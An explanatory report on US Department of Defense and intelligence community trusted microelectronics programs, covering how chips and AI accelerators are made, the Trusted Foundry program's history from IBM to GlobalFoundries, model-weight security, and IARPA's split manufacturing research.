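# Trusted microelectronics programs of the US Department of Defense and intelligence community

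## What a trusted chip is, and how an AI accelerator is made

Through trusted microelectronics programs, the US Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) and the US intelligence agencies try to obtain chips that no adversary has copied, altered or cut off from supply. The best known, the Trusted Foundry program, began in 2004. It and its successors have dealt mostly with chips that the government orders in small numbers for radios, satellites, missiles and encryption equipment. The growth of AI has since made another kind of chip worth protecting, the AI accelerator. This is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centers, and a single developer may want hundreds of thousands of them.

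A chip is a small rectangle of silicon that holds tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the metal wires that connect them. Engineers call the bare rectangle a die. Some chips are catalog products that anyone can order. Others are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are custom chips for one use or one customer. Most of the trusted programs concern ASICs. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other organizations' designs.

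### What DoD means by trust

Department of Defense cybersecurity policy sets three objectives for its systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three apply to chips.

Confidentiality means that the secrets in a chip stay secret. An encryption chip for a military radio loses confidentiality if someone at the factory copies its layout and works out how the encryption operates. Integrity means that the chip does what its designers intended and nothing more. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, says an attacker might add a kill switch, a backdoor or covert data capture. Such an addition is usually called a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. Availability, which Glum prefers to call "accessibility", means that DoD can get the chip and use it when it needs to. In his example, availability fails when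 the military must build many weapons quickly during a war and the production line stops for lack of chips.

The body that turns these aims into rules is the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the part of DoD that accredits trusted suppliers. In DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the agency defines trust as confidence in one's ability to secure national security systems, and it gains that confidence by assessing the people and processes that design, make and distribute the chips. It asks four things of a trusted source:

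- an assured chain of custody for both classified and unclassified chips;
- no reasonable threat of disruption to supply;
- prevention of any modification or tampering, deliberate or accidental;
- protection against reverse engineering, exposure of what the chip does, and outside study of its weak points.

Securing the supply of chips protects availability, preventing tampering protects integrity, and preventing reverse engineering protects confidentiality. The chain of custody supports all three, because someone could steal, swap or study parts that sat in a warehouse for a week without records.

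DMEA's definition covers people and processes, and doesn't require anyone to inspect the finished chip. The Department of Defense's newer *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) defines trusted microelectronics as parts that function as intended and are free of exploitable vulnerabilities, including unintentional ones. This standard is much harder to meet, because a supplier can show an auditor its guards, clearances and custody records, but nobody can show that a chip with billions of transistors has no exploitable flaw. The instruction therefore allows "evidence-based assurance", meaning justified confidence drawn from a risk-informed evaluation of evidence, and counts the use of an accredited supplier as one of several pieces of evidence.

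A chip can do well on one property and badly on another. A foreign foundry may build a circuit exactly as drawn and deliver it on time while an employee passes the layout to an intelligence service. That chip has integrity and availability but not confidentiality. A guarded plant with cleared staff may keep the design private and build it correctly, then close the production line ten years before the weapon that uses the chip is retired. Glum describes out-of-production parts as an all-too-common problem for DoD.

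Catalog parts have their own security strengths and weaknesses. *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group* (2017), a study by members of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, noted that a widely used commercial chip faces security challenges around the world and that its maker documents and fixes the faults. But an adversary can buy the same chip and search it for an unpublished flaw. Custom chips can have such flaws too, but the working group presumed that an adversary would have difficulty obtaining a custom chip and its design files if the chip came through a trusted flow.

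### From design to server

Many organizations handle an AI accelerator before it reaches a data center. Suppose a company wants to build an accelerator but, like most accelerator designers, owns no factory.

The chip company's engineers describe the circuit's behavior in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Design software turns that text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, which fixes the position of every shape on every layer of the chip. The company licenses some circuit blocks from other firms, such as those for memory interfaces or high-speed links, and follows the foundry's design rules. The people who could read or alter the design at this stage therefore include the company's own engineers, the vendors of the blocks, the makers of the design software, the administrators of the company's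 network and anyone who has broken into that network. An attacker can make a change at this stage with little effort, and the later steps copy it onto every chip.

The next step is tape-out, the handover of the finished design to the foundry. A mask shop, often the foundry's own, turns the layout into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Each set of masks can be used for only one product. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), a report for DoD, calls masks critical and expensive components. The staff who prepare the mask data have the complete layout, so they can read the whole design and are well placed to change a few shapes among billions.

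The foundry then builds the transistors, a stage called the front end of line. Machines deposit material on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, project a mask's pattern onto it with light, etch some of the material away and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this with each mask. According to Radack and colleagues, the process takes hundreds of steps and six to twelve weeks from start to finish, and each step must succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each of 500 steps succeeded exactly 99.9 percent of the time, only about 61 percent of the product would be good. Foundry engineers therefore watch the process closely, but according to the same study, they cannot directly measure some important properties of the devices. That could make it hard to detect an insider who weakened a few transistors.

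The foundry lays the metal wiring on top of the transistors, with the finest wires at the bottom and coarser ones above. This stage is called the back end of line. Ordinarily one company makes both the transistors and the wiring, so its staff can read the entire circuit and could alter any layer. Split manufacturing relies on the fact that someone with only the transistor layers would know much less about the circuit.

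Test engineers then touch probes to each die, run test patterns through it and reject the failures before a saw cuts the wafer apart. An insider can learn from the patterns how the chip should behave, and a dishonest tester could pass altered dies. At this point or after packaging, the maker may also write data into individual chips, such as a serial number or a secret key that the chip later uses to prove its identity, and anyone who copies that key can build a fake chip that passes for the real one.

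The biggest difference between an accelerator and the chips that the trusted programs handled in their early years is the packaging. A simple chip goes alone into a protective case with electrical contacts. An accelerator uses advanced packaging, which joins one or more large processor dies to several stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through dense connections that carry data between them. The memory comes from a different manufacturer than the processor, with its own designers, factories and suppliers. A malicious packaging company could substitute a die, add one, or tap the connections, even if the processor left the foundry exactly as designed.

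Finally, an assembler mounts the packages on circuit boards with power regulators, network chips and a small management computer, loads firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and ships the server. The assembler's staff, the firmware developers and the carriers all have access. DoD has found such chains hard to track in its own weapons, where, Glum writes, parts and manufacturing steps can lie five to twenty tiers below the prime contractor.

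In August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, published its own account of where an adversary might interfere with a custom chip. *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, an article in Intelligence Community News, reports that the NSA's catalog sorts the threats into 18 categories. According to Rambus, a company that sells circuit blocks, an accompanying NSA report covers stages from the design requirements through software tools, tape-out, wafer manufacture, test and packaging to delivery and user documentation. Rambus also notes that the report deals mainly with single dies in ordinary packages and leaves multi-chip modules, 3D packaging, firmware and software outside its main scope. An AI accelerator is a multi-die package that runs a great deal of firmware, so much of what sets it apart from other chips falls outside that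 scope.

### Why a US factory is not enough

Glum writes that fabricating chips in the United States will not by itself ensure that they are free of defects, malware or spyware, though people often treat "made in America" and "trusted" as the same thing. He adds that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides the current subsidies for US chip factories, did not explicitly address trust.

The way an accelerator is made shows why he is right. A US foundry handles only the middle of the process. The licensed blocks, design software, memory and package can each come from somewhere else, and a Trojan in a licensed block will end up in the chip whether the factory is in Arizona or Taiwan. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe or recruit workers at a US factory. A US location does lower the risk that a war or blockade in East Asia cuts off supply, and it puts the plant within reach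 of US inspectors and courts. These benefits mostly improve availability, while establishing a chip's integrity takes evidence about the design, the process or the finished part.

### How DoD lost its influence over the industry

DoD could once have demanded such evidence. In the mid-1960s, according to Radack and colleagues, it bought more than half of all integrated circuits and paid a premium for early access to technology it needed for systems such as the Minuteman II missile. Suppliers competed for its business, and it could steer what they developed. By 2016 the market had grown to about $333 billion a year and DoD's share had fallen to just under 1 percent.

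Other estimates vary widely. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal year 2015 put the defense market at less than 0.1 percent of the total. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* gives a range of $6.84 billion to $25 billion for military and aerospace chips in 2023, or 1.3 to 4.7 percent of the $526.8 billion total, but that category includes more than DoD. Most studies repeat the figure "below 1 percent." DoD would not be an important customer by any of these estimates, and the NDIA working group concluded that the government's purchasing power was too small to influence the industry.

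DoD's small orders add to the problem. It buys many different designs and few copies of each, which National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) describes as "low-volume, high-mix" demand. Modern factories are built to make many copies of few designs. According to Radack and colleagues, a typical leading-edge plant produces 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more. The wafers travel in sealed carriers of 25, enough for about 100,000 chips measuring 4 mm by 4 mm. Even one carrier is a very large quantity for most DoD programs, yet to make it the factory has to reset some of its equipment and assign engineers who could have been helping a customer with a hundred times the volume.

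One remedy is the multi-project wafer, on which several customers share a set of masks and divide the dies. It works well for prototypes, but it forces every customer to use the same process steps, limits the area and number of dies each receives, and adds delay while a broker fits the designs together.

DoD cannot easily solve this problem by building its own leading-edge factory. Radack and colleagues estimated in 2016 that one would cost $10 billion to $14 billion and be overtaken by newer technology after about five years. The National Academies now put the cost in the tens of billions. A smaller plant would save less than one might hope, because tool costs do not fall in proportion to capacity. No single plant could make the full range of chips that DoD uses, from radiation-hardened memory to gallium nitride radio circuits.

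Companies that do own such factories have little reason to accommodate DoD. The National Academies say that leading firms do not seek DoD's business, and sometimes avoid it, because of small volumes, slow procurement, security requirements and export restrictions. Firms told Radack and colleagues that government audits and citizenship rules for staff would be an unacceptable burden, given their multinational workforces.

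Accelerators avoid the problem of low volume because AI developers order a single design in very large numbers, which foundries prefer. A very large processor die is about 800 square millimeters, so the same carrier of 25 wafers holds only about 1,600 of them, before losses to defects. But according to the National Academies, AI and data analytics for defense need very large volumes of the most advanced commercial chips, and DoD's present policies prevent it from using most of them because foreign-owned companies make them abroad.

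### Model weights and Security Level 5

The AI model on an accelerator may be worth far more than the accelerator itself. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, while generating a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a model someone already has costs less than half a cent. RAND ranks the security of AI systems on five levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), describes a system that could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. SL5 requires formal verification of key hardware components and strong limits on who may supply them. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator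 needs them in decrypted form to compute with them, so a Trojan inside the processor could copy them or leak the keys. For protecting the weights, the integrity of the chip therefore matters more than the secrecy of its layout. An AI developer loses little if foundry staff know how the accelerator works, as long as none of them has used that knowledge to plant a Trojan.

### The programs in order

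*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) finds that DoD has funded chip research quickly but has been mostly reactive in making policy on access and supply. The sequence of programs supports this finding, since several of them followed industry changes that DoD did not control.

- **2004:** DoD and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program, with IBM as the foundry.
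- **About 2007:** DMEA begins to accredit other suppliers, including design, packaging and test firms.
- **Late 2000s and early 2010s:** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds TRUST and IRIS, two programs on detecting tampering in chips.
- **Early 2010s:** IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, tries split manufacturing in its Trusted Integrated Chips program.
- **About 2020:** DoD starts RAMP, for secure chip design and prototyping with commercial firms, and SHIP, for advanced packaging in the United States.
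- **2021:** Intel signs on to RAMP-C, which is meant to open a commercial US foundry to defense designs.
- **2023:** GlobalFoundries, which had taken over IBM's chip factories, wins a ten-year supply contract.
- **2024:** Intel receives $3 billion for Secure Enclave, to make leading-edge chips for the government.

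## The Trusted Foundry program, from IBM to GlobalFoundries

The Trusted Foundry program began as a contract with IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress, attributes the program to DoD's and the NSA's growing reliance on foreign chipmakers and their need for a supplier to fill small government orders. IBM got the contract without competition because in 2004 it was the only US-based company that could make trusted chips as advanced as the military and intelligence agencies wanted.

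SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) describes a ten-year agreement, initially valued at more than $600 million, under which IBM made small runs of specialized chips at East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. Mak calls it an annual contract. The two descriptions could both be right if DoD renewed its commitment each year within a longer agreement.

The NSA created the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) to manage the contract for the whole government. A weapons program that wanted a few hundred chips would probably not have interested IBM by itself, but through TAPO it could order under terms the NSA had already negotiated. TAPO has since moved to DMEA, which says the office now arranges shared wafer runs, dedicated prototypes, production in high or low volume, a library of standard circuit blocks, and limited packaging and test.

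Encryption was the most pressing need. In its budget request for fiscal year 2012, the Department of Defense called access to the trusted foundry "absolutely necessary" for secure communications and cryptography. According to the same document, the program supplied chips to the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA in 2010.

### Accrediting other suppliers

IBM could not meet every need because many weapons use old or unusual chips. A secure foundry is also of limited use if the designer or the packaging company can leak the layout. In 2006, according to Mak, DoD opened the program to firms with older technologies. DMEA wrote the accreditation criteria, which included security clearances for the plant and its staff.

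The list of suppliers grew quickly. By August 2014 it had 63 companies besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips. The National Academies later counted 72, of which 22 could provide full foundry services. The total has since reached 83, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*. Many firms hold several accreditations, and Chesebrough (2023) counted 193 accredited services in nine areas.

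These totals do not measure how much DoD used the companies. Industry officials told GAO that they had made minimal use of accredited suppliers other than IBM, mainly because the others did not offer the same technologies, especially the advanced ones. GAO defined "leading-edge" generously, counting anything at 90 nm or smaller when Intel was already selling 14 nm processors. Accreditation gave DoD more suppliers it was allowed to use, but IBM was still the only one at the leading edge.

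### One classified chip through the trusted flow

Suppose that in about 2016 a contractor needed an encryption chip with a classified layout for a military radio. DMEA's supplier lists suggest a route the chip could have taken.

DMEA must accredit each company on the route before any work starts. It assesses the company and asks the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defense contractors, to grant clearances to the facility and its people. That agency also approves the computer systems that cleared contractors use to hold classified data. DMEA reviews every accreditation each year.

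The contractor then takes its requirements to an accredited design house. General Dynamics had one in Scottsdale, Arizona. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists it as both a designer and a broker, a firm that places orders with other suppliers for its customers. Cleared engineers there would design the circuit on an approved system. They could take some standard blocks from TAPO's library instead of licensing them from an unvetted vendor, but they would still depend on commercial design software.

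A contractor that wants only a few dozen prototypes can join one of TAPO's multi-project wafers, which combine several customers' designs in one run. The organization that combines the designs holds every customer's layout, and DMEA accredits this service, called aggregation, separately.

The combined layout then goes to an accredited mask shop. According to the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2016), the former IBM plant at Essex Junction, near Burlington, was accredited for both mask making and fabrication. Few such shops were available. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) reports that DoD officials at a workshop for the Air Force that year said they were looking for a commercial mask supplier and working out how to buy from one securely.

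The foundry built the wafers at Essex Junction or East Fishkill. Both were commercial factories that also took trusted work, so protection depended on controlling who could handle the classified data, masks and wafers.

After fabrication, the wafers go to an accredited firm for packaging and testing. TAPO itself offers limited services at this stage, but the lists of accredited firms include specialists such as DPA Components International in California. When customers share a wafer, the packaging firm must return each customer's dies only to that customer. It must also account for rejected dies, because a spy can learn as much about a layout from a broken die as from a working one.

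The chain of custody is the series of transfers in which one accredited company passes the chip or its data to another. If a company in the chain lacks accreditation, the chip leaves the trusted flow for that step. Under the NSA's guidance of August 2026, as Rambus summarizes it, a program should carry out additional checks unless accredited suppliers did all of the development and manufacturing.

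The flow protects the layout well against outsiders but less well against a disloyal employee with clearance. As described here, it does not require anyone to compare the finished chip with the design.

### When DoD requires the trusted flow

The rule stands in Instruction 5200.44, which DoD first issued in 2012 and reissued as the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). Whether it applies depends on the system that will use the chip and on whether the chip is custom. The instruction covers:

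- national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, cryptographic and weapons systems;
- any DoD system for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact;
- other systems that a DoD component judges critical to a military or intelligence mission;
- systems that support functions such as nuclear weapons, missile defense, protected satellite communications and national leadership command, as the components prioritize them.

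For these systems, DoD must use a DMEA-accredited supplier for custom-designed, custom-manufactured chips and the services used to make them. The requirement also covers custom chips tailored for a specific military use. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the DoD component concerned (such as a military department or defense agency) can approve another source after considering the risks.

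A newer instruction from June 2025 keeps this order of preference. The Department of Defense tells its components to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. It also accepts evidence-based assurance, and other risk-based methods that a component head has approved.

The custom-chip rule doesn't apply to most chips in US weapons. The Department of Defense (2014) estimated that the custom chips it bought through the trusted chain made up about 10 percent of the logic-bearing chips in its systems. The rest were mostly catalog products, including processors and field-programmable gate arrays (chips that the customer configures after buying them). One participant in the Air Force workshop said that such parts make up most of the chips in mission-critical systems and that the policies on trusted suppliers don't address them. DoD must still manage the risk when a catalog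 part does a critical job, but the part's maker doesn't need accreditation.

Chips inside larger products also escape oversight. Workshop participants said that vendors of embedded systems, small computers built into other equipment, rarely hand over design documents or records of where parts came from. A chip that generates random numbers for encryption could enter a weapon this way without DoD knowing who made it. One participant called lax enforcement by program offices one of the biggest problems, and an industry speaker said that many government staff did not know what the instruction required. These were individuals' remarks, and nobody at the workshop measured how often programs broke the rule.

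DoD may put a GPU that Nvidia sells to any customer in a covered system without sending it through the trusted flow, because the GPU is a catalog part. If DoD commissioned its own AI accelerator for the same system, it would need to use an accredited foundry or get a senior official's approval to use another.

### IBM pays to leave

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories, including the trusted foundry, to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. According to NSWC Crane (2017), a Navy laboratory in Indiana, the chip unit was unprofitable and IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries to take it.

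The government could have tried to block the deal through the federal committee that reviews foreign purchases of US companies on security grounds, but the committee approved it. The companies completed the transfer in July 2015. At a US House hearing that October, a speaker complained that the review committee had let a foreign-owned company acquire DoD's only US-based source of leading-edge chips.

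GAO's criticism also covered the years before the sale. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, had warned that DoD had no overall vision of its future chip needs and dealt with supply problems only as they arose, and had urged it to act quickly. A decade later, Mak told Congress, DoD's strategy addressed the risks of malicious content in chips and leaked secrets, but not the risk of relying on a single supplier. GAO looked at other accredited companies, other US-owned foundries and foundries abroad, and found no near-term alternative to the plants IBM was giving up. It said the longer-term options it examined, including a government-owned factory, all had risks and limitations. The public version omits the details of why each option fell short because DoD considered them sensitive.

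IBM's departure shows how little the contract could guarantee. DoD could pay for capacity in a plant and set rules for the people in it, but it could not make an unprofitable business attractive to its owner, and its own orders were far too small to help.

### Why DoD did not build its own foundry

A government-owned plant would have solved the ownership problem, but the Defense Science Board (2017) found that the capital cost of a DoD-owned trusted foundry "is not a feasible expense." The published report gives no figure, but Radack and colleagues' estimate of at least $10 billion, made at about the same time, suggests why, especially since DoD's own orders could not fill the plant.

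DoD can make some of its own chips. In its budget documents for fiscal year 2015, the department described DMEA as its "supplier of last resort", with licenses that let it provide parts no longer available on the commercial market. This helps a program that needs spares for an old missile, but it doesn't provide the advanced technology that the board had in mind.

The board called the trusted foundry an interim solution. It expected foreign ownership and commercial competition to weaken DoD's ability to restrict who worked in the plant. It also doubted the program's basis, because DoD had mostly judged chips by their supplier's pedigree, and the board considered trust based on accepted beliefs the weakest form of assurance. It recommended a long-term plan for using commercial foundries that would not rely on trust alone, and research on how to detect or prevent tampering.

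The board thought that DoD could control the design of custom chips at low risk. Manufacturing was harder because DoD needed factories that belonged to someone else. This suggests having cleared people design the chip and using technical methods to protect it in a factory DoD does not control. Several later programs tried versions of this approach.

### The trusted node falls behind

Sources disagree about how advanced the trusted plants were in the late 2010s. The National Academies write that 90 nm was the most advanced node the program supported around 2018. Merritt (2017) reported in the EE Times article *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government's single trusted plant was limited to 32 nm and larger.

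Merritt's figure is probably right. The 2016 supplier list includes both former IBM plants as accredited foundries, and East Fishkill, the more advanced of the two, had made 32 nm chips for IBM. DoD also paid GlobalFoundries for a supply of 45 nm chips in 2022, which would be odd if DoD's designs had stopped at 90 nm. The Academies may have been thinking of the Vermont plant, or of GAO's use of 90 nm as the threshold for "leading-edge." The difference matters little for AI, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC was selling 7 nm chips by 2018, and a competitive accelerator could not have been made at either 90 or 32 nm.

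GlobalFoundries was developing a 7 nm process that might have closed the gap. In 2018 it stopped that work and concentrated on older and more specialized technologies. The decision didn't affect DoD's existing supply, but DoD now depended for advanced chips on a company that had stopped developing leading-edge processes.

In October of that year, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that DoD was at very high risk of soon losing GlobalFoundries as a source altogether and had no plan for this. GlobalFoundries kept supplying DoD, however, and moved some of the work to Malta, New York, the site of its most advanced US plant. The $117 million agreement of 2022 was for 45 nm chips made there.

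DMEA accredited the Malta plant on May 30, 2023, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). The accreditation extends to the company's most advanced process, 12 nm. Semiconductor Digest quotes DMEA's director as saying it would give DoD the most advanced node for custom chips available from any accredited supplier. Malta holds "Category 1A" status, which GlobalFoundries describes as the highest level of security for accredited manufacturing. The step from 32 to 12 nm was a real gain for designers of radios and satellites, though leading foundries had by then reached 3 nm.

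The ten-year supply contract followed that September. Munoz, in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, puts it at $3.1 billion, with $17.3 million up front. The $3.1 billion is a ceiling on what the government may order, and the initial payment was less than 1 percent of that. If DoD used the full amount, it would spend about $310 million a year. That is roughly five times the yearly average of the first IBM contract, before adjusting for inflation, but still very little compared with sales of AI accelerators. The contract gives DoD and its contractors access to the company's circuit libraries, prototyping and volume production, and early access to new technologies.

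Munoz also calls this the third ten-year agreement between DoD and GlobalFoundries. The company had owned the trusted plants for only eight years, so the count presumably includes the contract with IBM.

DMEA has since accredited at least one more large plant. *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (I-Connect007, 2024) reports that the East Fishkill factory received Category 1A status in October 2024. IBM once made DoD's most advanced processors there, and GlobalFoundries later sold the plant to onsemi, which makes chips that control electric power. The site is now a trusted foundry again, for a different kind of product. I-Connect007 also reports that in November 2025 BAE Systems chose one of the Malta plant's advanced processes for defense chips that must survive in space.

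### The National Academies' criticism

In 2024 the National Academies concluded that the program, meant to give DoD access to the chip industry, had instead cut it off. Makers of advanced chips did not use the trusted plants, which had fallen far behind. Designers working with those plants therefore also lacked the newer circuit blocks and manufacturing methods available elsewhere.

As an example of the delay, the Academies cite a jam-resistant GPS chip for the Air Force, part of a billion-dollar project. Engineers finished the design quickly, but officials then spent years getting through the regulations to justify the use of US facilities. The Academies don't say how much of that delay came from Instruction 5200.44 and how much from export controls or other rules, so the example is hard to use as evidence against the trusted foundry alone.

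The National Academies recommend that DoD speed up development of its evidence-based system for judging chips, so that programs can use the new US plants that the CHIPS Act subsidizes. Once the system exists, program managers should be able to obtain chips without further review. They also want DoD to revise the policies that keep it from manufacturing in commercial facilities.

In a box in the same chapter, the Academies apply the argument to AI. DARPA had recognized by 2017 that AI was about to change quickly, but DoD studied the technology and funded small projects while companies spent billions of dollars on infrastructure. Decisions Microsoft made in 2018 led to the AI supercomputer it announced in 2020, which became a foundation for ChatGPT. The Academies write that DoD would have needed to start at about the same time to have a similar machine, and that its security rules would have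 required it to make its own chips at 90 nm.

The limits of the trusted foundry do not fully explain why DoD did not build a comparable supercomputer. Microsoft bought commercial GPUs for its machine instead of designing a new processor, and the rule on custom chips would not have stopped DoD from doing the same. The Academies say that other DoD policies keep it from using most advanced chips made abroad, and those policies may have contributed. But their account fits best with DoD having chosen to spend money on studies and small initiatives instead of a large machine. The foundry's limits do explain why DoD could not have made a competitive accelerator of its own design, though they were only part of that problem. The Academies write that DoD would struggle to design competitive chips for the newest nodes even if it got the manufacturing for free.

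Some DoD officials had been harsher than the Academies. In May 2020 the department's director for modernization research told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) quotes him and cites internal documents stating that DoD was phasing out the trusted certification approach. A more senior official, the Deputy Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, objected that the report mischaracterized how well the model worked. He added that nobody could plan a transition until the new method had been proven. The Inspector General replied that the report took no position on the effectiveness of either approach.

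DoD has not phased the program out. DMEA accredited the Malta fab a year after that exchange, and DoD kept the requirement for accredited suppliers when it reissued the instruction in 2024. In its August 2026 guidance, the NSA still tells programs to use these suppliers unless they request a waiver.

### The case for the program

The Trusted Foundry program has lasted partly because DoD still needs a factory that will accept small orders, which commercial foundries rarely do. DMEA says that only this program guarantees access to advanced services at low volume. The Academies write that even raising an order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would leave it too small for a modern development cycle, and that attempts to pool government demand have largely failed. A government program that needs 2,000 chips can't count on a commercial foundry to take the job, even if it has good methods for checking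 the finished chips, but TAPO's contract gets it a place in the production line.

That access survived the sale of the factories and GlobalFoundries' withdrawal from 7 nm. But it had always been limited to what the supplier chose to make, so DoD's most advanced option did not improve for years. This is tolerable for many military chips, because a radio or a missile may stay in service for decades and its designers often care more about whether they can still buy the chip in fifteen years than about the newest node. It is a much more serious limitation for AI accelerators, where each generation brings large gains in speed and energy efficiency.

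DoD also needs to keep chip designs secret. If someone at the factory copies a layout, inspecting the finished chip won't undo the leak, so DoD has to control who sees the layout from the start. Cleared staff, approved computer systems and custody records are established ways of doing that. DMEA says that the trusted flow is sufficient to protect "critical program information", DoD's term for details that would make US forces lose their technical advantage if an adversary got them. The critics' strongest points concern the age of the technology and the weak evidence about the finished chip's integrity. They object much less to using clearances to keep a design secret.

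Secrecy is harder to maintain in a larger factory. DMEA can vet the staff of a small design house fairly easily. The Malta plant has about 2,500 employees, and a newer plant making accelerators would also draw on foreign engineers, equipment vendors and packaging firms. The Defense Science Board expected companies under commercial pressure to resist limits on whom they could employ. If part of the circuit never reached the foundry, DoD would have less need to vet its workers.

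## IARPA's Trusted Integrated Chips program and split manufacturing

Split manufacturing keeps part of the circuit away from the foundry. One factory, which can be overseas and untrusted, makes the transistors and sometimes the lowest layers of wiring. A secure factory in the United States then adds the rest of the wiring. Staff at the first factory see all the transistors but few of the connections between them, so they should find it hard to copy the circuit or to pick a useful place for a Trojan. The secure factory doesn't need the ability to make advanced transistors, which the trusted plants lacked.

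According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed split manufacturing to DARPA in about 2006. IARPA turned the idea into a program and in July 2011 invited companies and universities to a briefing on Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC).

### What IARPA asked for

In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, Polla (2011) told prospective bidders that US policy was not keeping up with the large commercial foundries. He wanted the intelligence agencies to have the best chips those foundries could make, with close to 100 percent assurance that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

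His slides assigned roughly 15 to 25 masks to the overseas foundry and 1 to 8 to the secure US factory, for a total of 16 to 33. These numbers fit poorly with another part of the briefing, which called for a split after the first or second metal layer. A copper wiring layer usually takes two masks, one for the wires and one for the vias, the vertical plugs that join it to the layer below, so eight masks would make about four layers. Polla also said that the most advanced chips had up to 12 layers. For a 12-layer chip, an early split would leave the secure factory at least ten layers to make, which would take about 20 masks. A count of 1 to 8 suits either a simple chip or a much later split.

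IARPA planned three phases over four years. The first would last 18 months and start at 130 nm, an old process by then. The second and third would last 15 months each and move through an intermediate node to 22 nm, which was about to become the most advanced on the market. Polla suggested example density targets for split chips of more than 50 percent in the first phase, 90 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third, presumably compared with ordinary chips at the same node.

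The agency also wanted ways to disguise the transistor layers, new methods of checking for added circuits, and designs that stacked other devices on top of the chip. Polla expected that malicious circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered", because the secure factory would control the wiring. The claim about power is doubtful if the chip is split after the first metal layer. In many designs this layer contains the rails that supply power to each row of gates, so a malicious circuit under a rail would receive power too.

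IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* lists seven prime contractors. One was the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, whose MOSIS service combined the designs onto shared wafers. Sandia National Laboratories coordinated the work between the factories. GlobalFoundries made the transistor layers and IBM's trusted plant at Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring. The other six contractors designed chips, and each put something of its own on top. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7*, a report on a conference talk from October 2013, describes these additions:

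- Carnegie Mellon added tiny piezoelectric mechanical devices to a chip with digital, analog and memory circuits.
- Cornell added ultrasonic communication to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA).
- LGS Innovations, a company that came out of Bell Labs, added optical components.
- Northrop Grumman added high-frequency radio circuits made of indium phosphide.
- Raytheon Vision Systems added an image sensor.
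- Stanford added a new type of memory that stores data as electrical resistance.

The teams were building sensors, radios and specialized memory rather than large processors. In these devices, the extra layer on top mattered as much as the transistors underneath.

### How a wafer passes through two factories

Every foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of rules and models describing what its machines can make. A split chip needs a hybrid kit, with one foundry's rules for the lower layers and the other's for the upper ones. The designers lay out the entire chip with this kit and then divide the file, which is easy because a layout file stores the shapes layer by layer. The first foundry gets the transistor layers and, for example, the first metal layer, and the second gets everything above.

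Designers can split the stack only where the first factory has finished a metal layer. In dual damascene, the method that advanced factories use for copper wiring, the factory etches the trench for a wire and the hole for the via beneath it, then fills both with metal in a single step. As Perez and Pagliarini explain, the same foundry must therefore make a via and the wire above it.

The second factory's vias must also fit on the first factory's wires. In its simplest form the rule is

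w ≥ v + 2e

where *w* is the narrowest wire that the first factory makes on its last layer, *v* is the width of the second factory's via, and *e* is the margin of metal that the second factory requires on each side of the via. If the via is 100 nm wide and the margin is 20 nm, the wire must be at least 140 nm wide. At modern nodes this inequality isn't enough, because the required margin also depends on the shape of the wire's end and on how many of its sides enclose the via. Two processes count as compatible if a single via shape satisfies both sets of rules, but designers need several shapes to route signals and power without wasting much space.

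After adding the first metal layer, the first factory takes the wafers off its line, protects the exposed surface and ships them. The second factory has to inspect their dimensions and electrical behavior on arrival. *Physical Design for Secure Split Manufacturing of ICs* (Nenni, 2019) lists this inspection among the unsolved fabrication problems, along with the compatibility of the two factories' protective coatings and wiring materials.

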